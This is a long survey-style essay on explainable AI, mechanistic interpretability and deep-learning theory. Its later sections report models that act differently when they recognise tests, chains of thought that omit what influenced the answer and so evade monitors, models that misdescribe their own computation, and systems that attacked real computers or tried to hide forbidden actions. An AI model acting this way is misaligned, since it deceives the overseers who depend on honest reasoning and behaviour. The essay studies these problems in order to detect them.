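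### Do explanations for developers need the same tests?

Many XAI papers offer tools for engineers rather than explanations for the public, and for some of these tools a survey of ordinary users is the wrong test. Guided Zoom, a method from DARPA's programme, compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier used in training, and corrects the decision if the two don't match. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft. Accuracy is the right measure here because the method works without anyone reading the explanation.

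Researchers also didn't need a user study to confirm that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, because editing the pictures showed that it did. Suh and colleagues similarly concede that user studies are unnecessary for research that uses explanations to discover scientific principles, because experts can check the principles directly.

But a claim that a tool helps developers also has to be tested with developers. Suh and colleagues mention earlier work showing that experts can greatly overestimate their understanding of methods they helped design. In another DARPA project, at Carnegie Mellon University, people used an explanation tool to look for classifiers that someone had tampered with during training, and as of September 2020 they did better than automated systems alone. This is the right kind of test for a debugging tool because it measures whether users find the fault. To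 show that heatmaps help engineers debug models, researchers would have to give heatmaps to only some engineers and compare how many faults each group finds.

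## Where does explainable AI stand within machine learning research?

Most explainable AI research starts with an already trained model and borrows from other disciplines to examine it. LIME fits a linear regression, a standard statistical tool, and SHAP applies a rule from game theory. User studies come from psychology and human-computer interaction, and much of what researchers say about contrast and causation comes from philosophy. The field provides reasons that people can check and ways to find faults in models. Researchers disagree about what kind of discipline explainable AI is and how much it has helped the people who build models.

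### Size and venues

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collects 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Jacovi searched for papers with at least two keywords typical of the field, such as "explainability" and "saliency", in the title or abstract, then added others from hand-made lists and by following citations. Suh and colleagues later found 18,254 papers from about a decade. The difference is a poor measure of the field's growth, because the two searches used different databases and terms, and Jacovi expects to have missed many less-cited papers.

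Computer science dominates the collection. Computer scientists working on XAI cite XAI papers from psychology and mathematics more often than those papers cite them. The reverse is true in medicine, so medical researchers mostly take methods from computer science. Some of the borrowing is shallow, since ten works account for 32% of the computer scientists' citations to philosophy, and a single article, "Accountable Algorithms", accounts for 44% of their citations to law.

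Much of this research appears at the main machine learning conferences. In the sample examined by *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), NeurIPS published the most XAI papers, with large jumps in 2018 and 2020. Numbers also rose steeply at ICML and at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The whole sample contained only eight papers from 2014 and 2015. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues counted 90 papers on "interpretability and analysis" at ACL and its sister conference EMNLP in 2020, and 160 in 2023. None of the other long-running topics they compared grew as fast.

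### Statistics about a learned function

A statistic reduces something large to a few numbers, as an average does with a list of incomes. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that post hoc explanations do the same to a trained model. They define a statistic of a function as a rule

F(f, D, x) → k numbers,

where f is the learned function, D a distribution of inputs and x one particular input. For SHAP, f is the bank's model, D describes the customers it uses for comparison, x is the applicant, and the output is one amount per input. LIME and counterfactual explanations also fit the definition, as does a model's error rate on new cases, which learning theorists try to bound. For some deep-learning methods, f has to be replaced by the network's parameters, since two networks can compute the same function and still get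 different heatmaps.

On this view, a set of numbers offered as an explanation is useful only if it has what Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation, meaning that the numbers make an intuitive question precise and people can see how the two are related. One way to argue for an interpretation is to show that different attempts to capture an idea agree. In the 1930s, for example, several very different definitions of what a machine can compute turned out to be equivalent. By contrast, feature attributions contradict one another, even though they are all meant to show which inputs matter.

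Another way is to list the properties any good answer must have and prove that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee's argument for SHAP has this form, but their conditions concern how to divide a score, not what someone can conclude from the shares. A counterfactual explanation does better because it shows what would have to change to get a different result.

Bordt and colleagues draw two practical conclusions. The first is that most explanation methods will mainly help experts, because they are more complicated than the simple statistics that even trained scientists misread. Scientists often mistake a p-value, for example, for the probability that there is no effect. The second is that people should use a good measure of something if one already exists. An auditor who suspects a bank of refusing too many foreign-born applicants should compare approval rates, not attributions.

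This account describes most of the field's output well, but it fits less well when the explanation is a written argument for an answer, like those in the LSAT experiments, because readers judge an argument by its steps.

### Questioning models or justifying decisions

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, think the confusion comes from treating two projects, "RED XAI" and "BLUE XAI", as one. The names come from security exercises, in which a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. In RED XAI, developers and researchers examine a model, usually while still building it, to find bugs or learn from it. Their explanations may be complicated as long as they are faithful. BLUE XAI serves customers and patients while the system is in use. Its explanations have to be simple, and they concern trust, ethics and legal rights.

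Judging one project by the standards of the other causes problems. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers ask for user studies of debugging tools that ordinary users will never see. In medical imaging, researchers often score a heatmap by how closely it matches a doctor's outline of the tumour. A poor match may mean that the heatmap is bad, but it may also mean that the model is relying on the wrong part of the image, which a developer needs to know. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits the people it is for.

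They argue that RED XAI gets too little attention, and cite widely read reviews from 2023 that are mostly about users and trust. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) agree in *Explainability in Context*, but give no count of their own. But reviews are a poor guide to practice. In the companies Bhatt and colleagues studied in 2019, explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers.

The division also fits some people badly. A rejected applicant who suspects the bank used the wrong income figure is a layperson, but wants to question the decision and needs a faithful explanation as much as an engineer does. Biecek and Samek count such people under BLUE XAI, and accept that some cases fit neither group neatly.

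### Mistaken assumptions about the tools

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) list eight misconceptions they often encounter at workshops and conferences. The most basic is that an explanation method needs no purpose. They describe a typical paper that calls models black boxes, mentions trust, proves some theorems, shows an attractive picture, and then shows its method outperforming others on a benchmark created by the same researchers.

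What a good explanation contains depends on its purpose. Suppose a bank rejected an applicant but would have approved them if they were ten years younger. A counterfactual explanation meant as advice should leave age out, since nobody can get younger. But if the applicant wants to challenge the bank for age discrimination, age is the most important thing to include.

Benchmarks have a related problem. Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with, so they pick a formal property, design a method to score well on it, and mark down methods designed for something else.

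Many methods also run a model on inputs unlike its training data, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy, can produce very different outputs for these inputs.

Freiesleben and König's most surprising claim is that XAI methods can't be wrong. Other researchers have shown that small changes to a model can make LIME or SHAP produce almost any explanation. Freiesleben and König reply that a simple description has to leave out most of a complicated model, and that the mistake is reading too much into it. This is a fair defence of SHAP, whose values are correct answers to a rather odd question. But they are too generous to the heatmaps that hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, because it is wrong to offer such a heatmap as an account of what that network learned.

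They deliberately name no offending papers, so their list can't show how common each mistake is.

### The user's understanding as the test

The human-centred view starts from the idea that an explanation fails if its recipient can't make sense of it, however accurate it is. Zhang and colleagues accordingly hold that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how its recipient perceives and receives it. They report that early evaluations rarely involved users, who then couldn't make much use of the results. Dhar and colleagues add that a technically sound explanation must also suit the person's goals, their circumstances and how much they can take in. Most explanation displays are still static, so a user who doesn't follow the first answer can't ask another question.

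Bordt and colleagues think this view sets expectations too high because it likens a program's explanation to a person's account of their own decision, a resemblance they consider superficial. A loan officer can answer follow-up questions about almost anything in the file, but a list of Shapley values is the answer to only one question, and many readers will mistake it for the answer to a different one.

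Researchers who take the human-centred view also can't rely on user ratings. In a study by Palod and colleagues, the explanations that people rated most helpful led them to accept wrong answers most often.

Freiesleben and König offer a way to reconcile much of this by separating what counts as an explanation of something from which explanation is good for a particular person. Conceptual analysis and mathematics can settle the first question, but answering the second requires experiments with people.

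### One word, two communities

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also try to make trained models understandable, yet many of them don't see themselves as part of XAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace part of the separation to the word itself, which researchers use in four senses:

- In the narrow technical sense, it covers work that finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output.
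- In the broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces.
- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. At the time, interpretability mostly meant heatmaps of photographs, and studies such as the one by Adebayo and colleagues had made many people sceptical of these heatmaps. Olah wanted a name to distinguish the new work, in which researchers looked for circuits, groups of components inside a network that together perform a task.

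This was a new approach for image classifiers. When the same researchers moved on to language models in 2021, others had been doing similar work there since about 2016. Language researchers had already linked particular behaviours to single units and layers, and had held their own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from this older community, say that the newcomers differed from it much more in culture than in method.

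Many of the newcomers had no background in language technology. They came to the subject because they feared advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers therefore never saw the work, and when it reached conferences, they complained that it reinvented their methods without citation. But the newcomers also brought enthusiasm and millions of dollars in grants from charities, and established researchers began to adopt the label.

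By then it was hard to say what the label excluded. In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for it. Gradient-based attribution also became a mechanistic tool, though it is closely related to the heatmaps Olah had wanted to leave behind.

Recent reviews still disagree on how mechanistic interpretability relates to explainable AI (XAI). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) leaves out "purely surface-level explanations" and methods that only query a model from outside, which would exclude LIME. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats mechanistic work as an addition to the XAI toolbox. Its search for papers on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning found only 23 from 2024, partly because many researchers do such work under other names. *Understanding AI from the Inside*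 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts XAI and mechanistic research in one history and describes previously scattered communities as converging on the name "mechanistic interpretability".

The two communities now face similar criticism. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims about a model's internals and to show that their findings are useful. Freiesleben and König had already asked much the same of XAI researchers.

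### Do explanations change how people build models?

The largest study of this question covers research on language technology up to 2023. Mosbach and colleagues collected every paper at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They also surveyed 138 people in the field in spring 2024, of whom 61% did not work on interpretability. Their category included any paper whose main aim was to understand language systems better, so it was broader than XAI.

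Researchers in other areas clearly read interpretability research. Most citations to it came from papers on other topics, and a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Among survey respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability research had given them research ideas.

Researchers can read interpretability work without depending on it, though. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. While 72% of respondents called it very important for research on bias, 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models.

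Citations show a similar pattern. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers on topics other than interpretability, most of which introduced popular datasets, models and methods. According to the citation database's automatic rating, interpretability research had strongly influenced 22 of them. Its influence was easier to find among less cited papers. Of the papers on other topics that drew heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods, such as methods for reducing bias.

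These figures have limits. A classifier assigned the topic of most papers and made a fair number of mistakes. Doctoral students made up 41% of the respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research, so the survey provides little evidence about companies.

Newer evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge interpretability partly by the decisions it makes possible, and they admit that successful examples are a small part of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on useful interpretability, 21.8% of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being useful enough. Orgad and colleagues blame incentives, because researchers can publish a new explanation method without showing that it helps anyone do anything.

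They also point out that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. AxBench, a test that also includes ordinary alternatives, found that prompting a language model or training it further often changes its behaviour more effectively than methods based on its internals do.

Their successful cases include a change in network design. Researchers had found that language models contain "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Older state-space models, a rival design, had no such mechanism. Orgad and colleagues say this finding directly influenced Mamba, a newer state-space model that can select which information to keep.

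### Improving models without explaining them

People who build models have a strong reason to ignore explainable AI. They can change the architecture or the data, retrain, and keep the change if test scores improve, without knowing why it worked. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that modern AI has advanced mainly in this way, with explanation lagging far behind performance. Nguyen wants to close this gap, but some respondents to Mosbach and colleagues' survey went further, concluding that good models need only scale and performance, and that interpretability helps people understand models but not build them.

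Orgad and colleagues reply that some faults, such as invented facts and bias, persist in larger models, and that ordinary tests detect these faults without showing where they come from. That is a reason to look for explanations, but it doesn't show that explanations will lead to fixes, and developers can also reduce such faults by trial and error. Cases in which an explanation led to a fix are better evidence that explanations are useful for this purpose.

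Some of the clearest use influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example were missing from its training data. With n examples, removing example z shifts the parameters by roughly

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example and the matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves. Suppose a bank estimates the repayment rate of self-employed borrowers from 20 old loans. Its records show 15 as repaid, so the estimate θ is 0.75, but a clerk has entered one repaid loan as a default. If the loss is ½(θ − z)², with z = 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, the gradient for that loan is 0.75 and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the loan would raise the estimate by 0.75/20, or 0.038. The true rise is 15/19 − 0.75, or 0.039.

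All five recorded defaults have the same influence here. In a model with more inputs, the incorrect one may stand out because similar borrowers repaid. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled training examples, and correcting them made their model more accurate. In 2025, Christopher Agia and colleagues used influence functions to find which demonstrations made a robot worse at the tasks it was learning, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

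Søgaard's warning that such methods are generally unreliable still applies, but it matters less here than in a refusal letter, because a developer can treat the list of harmful examples as a guess, retrain the model without them and measure what happens. Builders already trust this kind of test.

That works only if the test can detect the fault. The horse classifier's test could not, so someone had to discover that the classifier relied on the copyright tag before anyone could build a test that penalized this.

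## Does the division between systems and theory hold for large language models?

People can use a large language model for many tasks, whereas the horse classifier had only one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions. A bank can then use the model to answer customers, while a hospital uses the same parameters to summarise patients' notes. Each organisation adds its own instructions, documents for the model to draw on, tools such as a search engine, and sometimes other models that check the output. Researchers call such a system an agent if it carries out long tasks in many steps with little supervision.

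### A wrong answer from a bank's chat assistant

Suppose a borrower who has lost their job asks a bank's chat assistant whether they can pause repayments. The bank's software searches its policy documents, copies the closest match into the model's input and instructs the model to answer from it. The bank has allowed payment breaks since January, but the search returns last year's policy, and the assistant answers "no".

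A feature attribution method would probably attribute this answer to one sentence of the old policy. A closer study of the network might trace how that sentence led to the word "no". Both explanations could be faithful to the model without explaining the mistake, because the model correctly followed its instructions using an outdated document that someone at the bank had left in the search index.

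An engineer can find this out by changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose the engineer also tries an extra instruction, which tells the model not to rely on policies from earlier years:

| Document the search returns | Extra instruction about dates | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's policy | No | Payment breaks are not available (wrong) |
| Last year's policy | Yes | No current policy found |
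| This year's policy | No | Payment breaks are available (right) |
| This year's policy | Yes | Payment breaks are available (right) |

A different model that followed the same instructions would have made the same mistake. Either a newer document or the extra instruction would have prevented it, so the outdated document and the missing instruction both explain the mistake. The first explanation is useful to the people who maintain the documents, and the second to the people who write the instructions.

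Chance also complicates explanation, because software usually picks a language model's next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, an explanation of the model can account for the 30%, but not for why the random draw gave this customer a "no".

In an agent, each output becomes part of the next input. If an agent misreads a date in its third step and books the wrong flight in its twelfth, an explanation of the twelfth step will only trace the error to text the agent produced earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, lists random sampling, long conversations and tool use among the reasons a near-complete account of how a modern model works still seems far off.

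### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the model for features and the circuits that connect them. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". Single units in a network often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a second network to extract features instead of interpreting the units directly.

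Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model. It imitates the model's layers of units with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once.
2. They run a prompt and record which features are active and how strongly each one drives the others. The result is an "attribution graph". It includes error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
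3. They remove weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Without the last step, the researchers would have explained only the replacement, and their explanation would have the same weakness as TREPAN's trees. For example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using the state as an intermediate step.

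They used the same method on the sum 36 + 59. To work out what each feature responded to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph showed two paths running in parallel:

- On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

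The two paths together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. The answer is 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when they traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The model had described a correct way to add the numbers that was not the one it had used. The answer alone could not have revealed this, because both methods give 95.

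Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add directly, without such explanations to follow.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This change is better evidence than the graph alone because it shows that the feature affects the original model's output in a new setting.

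#### How far to trust such accounts

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The bank's assistant would have much longer prompts, because it would have to read whole documents.

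Features are also hard to label correctly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature turned out to concern green as a numerical code in web design. When the researchers asked for the code instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

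They then gave a language model ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change an answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the usual evidence, which is examples of text that activate each feature. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one drives. This suggests that people can't tell much about what a feature does from its name until they test it.

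### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, so it would be a convenient explanation if it were faithful.

The reasoning a model writes down sometimes matches the computation behind its answer. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

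In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often models leave such influences out. They added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

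A model can easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning, though, because it can use the hint without writing anything down. A long calculation is different if the model can't complete it without written steps, because those steps are then part of the calculation. As models improve, they need written steps for fewer problems, so less of their reasoning has to appear in the text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

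One response is to translate a model's internal activity directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model being explained. One copy describes a pattern of activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, so a description that omits important information should score badly.

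Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to look for unwanted behaviour. They found that the model's internal activity sometimes represented the situation as a test when its written output didn't mention one. They supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, and a fluent description can persuade a reader just as a fluent chain of thought can.

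### A mechanics of learning

None of this work explains why training produces networks that can add, plan or translate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory that explains this is now emerging, and calls it "learning mechanics". The name is an analogy with physics, where mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. During training, gradients similarly move a model through the space of its possible parameters.

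The guarantee for the bank's million candidate rules covered the worst case, whereas learning mechanics aims to predict what usually happens to aggregate quantities, such as the average loss, and to check those predictions by experiment. Simon and colleagues point out that such experiments are unusually easy because researchers know the exact rule by which the weights change and can record every weight. They attribute the difficulty of understanding learning to complexity rather than hidden information, much as Stein and Raidl do in their account of learning opacity.

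They offer five kinds of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become easier to describe in certain limits, for example as their layers become infinitely wide.
- Simple formulas describe some large-scale results, such as how the loss falls as models, data and computing power grow.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate.
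- Very different networks show some of the same behaviour.

A very small network is enough to illustrate an exact solution. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and that the correct output equals the input. Training should bring the product s = ab to 1. If the loss is ½(1 − s)², the weights start out equal and each step is very small, gradient descent follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

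For a network with only one weight, s, the corresponding equation is ds/dt = 1 − s. Starting from almost zero, the weight reaches 0.1 after about 0.1 units of time. The product of two weights, starting from 0.000001, takes 5.8 units to reach 0.1 and then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are small. An observer would see a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement, and in this case the equation gives both the cause and the timing.

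This network can compute only linear functions. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theorists have no general solvable model in which both the learning and the learned function are nonlinear, as they are in every network people use in practice.

Their best practical example concerns the learning rate. The best value usually falls as a network gets wider, so a value that works in a cheap trial run may fail in the full-sized model. Theorists studying very wide networks derived a way of scaling these settings, in which the learning rate takes the form

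η = η₀ × widthᶜ.

The theory gives the exponent c, and developers find η₀ by testing small models. If c were −1 for some part of a network, and the best learning rate at width 256 were 0.004, the rate at width 4,096 would be 0.004/16, or 0.00025. In experiments with the type of network used for language models, the best value of η₀ stayed nearly constant as width increased. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds this work, Simon compares the method to testing a small model of a bridge, which is useful only if engineers know how strength changes with size.

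The theory behind this scaling strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Theorists also can't yet predict from the data alone how quickly the loss will fall as a model grows.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of a model's outward behaviour to psychology.

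| Level | What researchers study | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Training and its aggregate results | How should the learning rate change in a wider network? | What does a particular feature mean? |
| Biology | Features and circuits in a trained model | Which internal steps led to 95? | Why did training produce those steps? |
| Psychology | Capabilities, personality and goals | Does the model act differently when it is being tested? | What inside the model causes the difference? |

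In their view, mechanistic interpretability is still mostly qualitative because meaningful categories are hard to define mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs in a photograph. Learning mechanics has the opposite limitation, because its quantities don't correspond to meaningful categories. In the Imbue interview, Simon says it would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why nerve cells fire without atomic physics.

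The comparison to physics and biology is helpful but imperfect, because those fields can both describe the same living cell at the same moment. Learning mechanics mostly describes how a network develops, while a circuit describes how the finished network works. Their relation is closer to that between evolution and anatomy, an analogy that Simon and colleagues also use.

#### When a discovery in one model becomes a question for theory

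Researchers found induction heads, the copying mechanism that influenced Mamba's design, by looking inside particular language models. Such a head can explain a single prediction, such as why a model follows "Mrs" with "Okafor" in a story that has already mentioned "Mrs Okafor". After researchers had seen these heads in several models and watched them emerge, they could ask which properties of text and of the network's design make them form during training. Simon and colleagues cite several theoretical studies of this question.

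Something similar happened with grokking, in which a small network learning arithmetic can get all its training examples right while failing on new ones, then start to get the new ones right after much more training. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and found that it represented the numbers with waves.

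On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. If each hour is an angle of 30°, 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. The network's method relied on identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

which gives (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0. The matching identity for the sine gives 1. Together they specify an angle of 90°, or 3 o'clock.

This describes what one network learned. Theorists have since tried to derive from the training process why networks learn to use waves for tasks like this. They could hardly have asked the question so precisely if nobody had first reverse-engineered a network.

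Whether such findings generalise depends on how similar different networks are. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal representations become more similar as the models get larger and better, even between image and text models. But they also report recent work in which the apparent similarity depended heavily on how researchers measured it. Finding a circuit in one Claude model is therefore at best a reason to look for it in others.

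### Can there be a theory of deep learning?

Many researchers doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible or worth the effort, and Simon and colleagues answer several of their objections. The most obvious objection is that people have been trying for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has given theorists many new regularities to explain and easy ways to test their ideas by experiment, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These points are a reason to keep trying, but they would apply equally to a project that was going to fail.

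Another objection is that theorists understand only toy networks, which are nothing like a modern language model. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of such models will take a long time, but they defend partial theories that already help with one part of the work, such as the rule for learning rates. That rule is a strong answer because developers can use it without waiting for a theory of the whole model.

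Some critics say that a model's high-level behaviour matters most, and that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to capture it. The comparison with physics, biology and psychology is meant to answer them by suggesting that people will probably need all three levels. But that answer depends on connections between the levels, which are mostly still missing. For example, Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a "feature" as an open problem.

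Others say the field really needs a theory of data, since a network's abilities come from patterns in its training data. Simon and colleagues agree that this is half the task. A learning method can't succeed on arbitrary data, so a theory has to describe what text, images and sound have in common. One known regularity is Zipf's law, by which a few words are extremely common and most are rare.

Finally, AI might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will work with AI on it, and add that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read. Their first point is weaker because it depends on how quickly AI improves at research. Overseers would need a readable theory even if AI discovered it.

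### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers who study trained models disagree about how much they need to understand. The ambitious camp wants a full explanation of how a network works, while the pragmatic camp wants enough understanding to solve a particular problem.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team moved to the pragmatic side. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into features, and had judged its progress by how accurately they reproduced that activity. It came to regard this measure as a mistake, because nobody could tell how much a slightly smaller error mattered. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The features were still useful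 for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

The essay's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

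A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. It had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted its priorities over the past year towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cited the decline of readable reasoning and cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone investigating such a case wants to know what led to that particular act, much as the borrower wants to know what led to the refusal.

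Researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but they are having more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also still pursues understanding for its own sake, through basic research on how models represent things and generalise.

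Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) offers new support for the ambitious programme. Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on interpreting a network's individual neurons because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run out of space, an idea known as superposition. Cammarata retrained an old image classifier with an improved architecture but the same size and data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

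Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The figures depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether such neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. These experiments used models with public weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody knows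 whether Cammarata's approach also works on companies' models with unpublished architectures.

Readable neurons would remove one obstacle, but knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how billions of connections produce an answer. The dispute about superposition is also partly about theory, because whether training packs unrelated concepts together when a network runs out of space is a question about learning in general. Researchers had based their answer on a few striking examples.

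### A division of object, generality or purpose?

With language models, it is hard to maintain a division in which explainable AI studies trained models and deployed systems while theory studies the learning process. Interpretability researchers also study how induction heads form during training, and Simon and colleagues want their theory to cover a network's final weights and internal representations as well.

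The two fields are even harder to separate by purpose. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will help engineers and support AI safety, while some interpretability researchers want only to know how networks work. The same discovery can serve both aims. An engineer could use the feature for adding 6 and 9 to find out why a model gets sums wrong, and a theorist could use it to test an account of how networks learn arithmetic.

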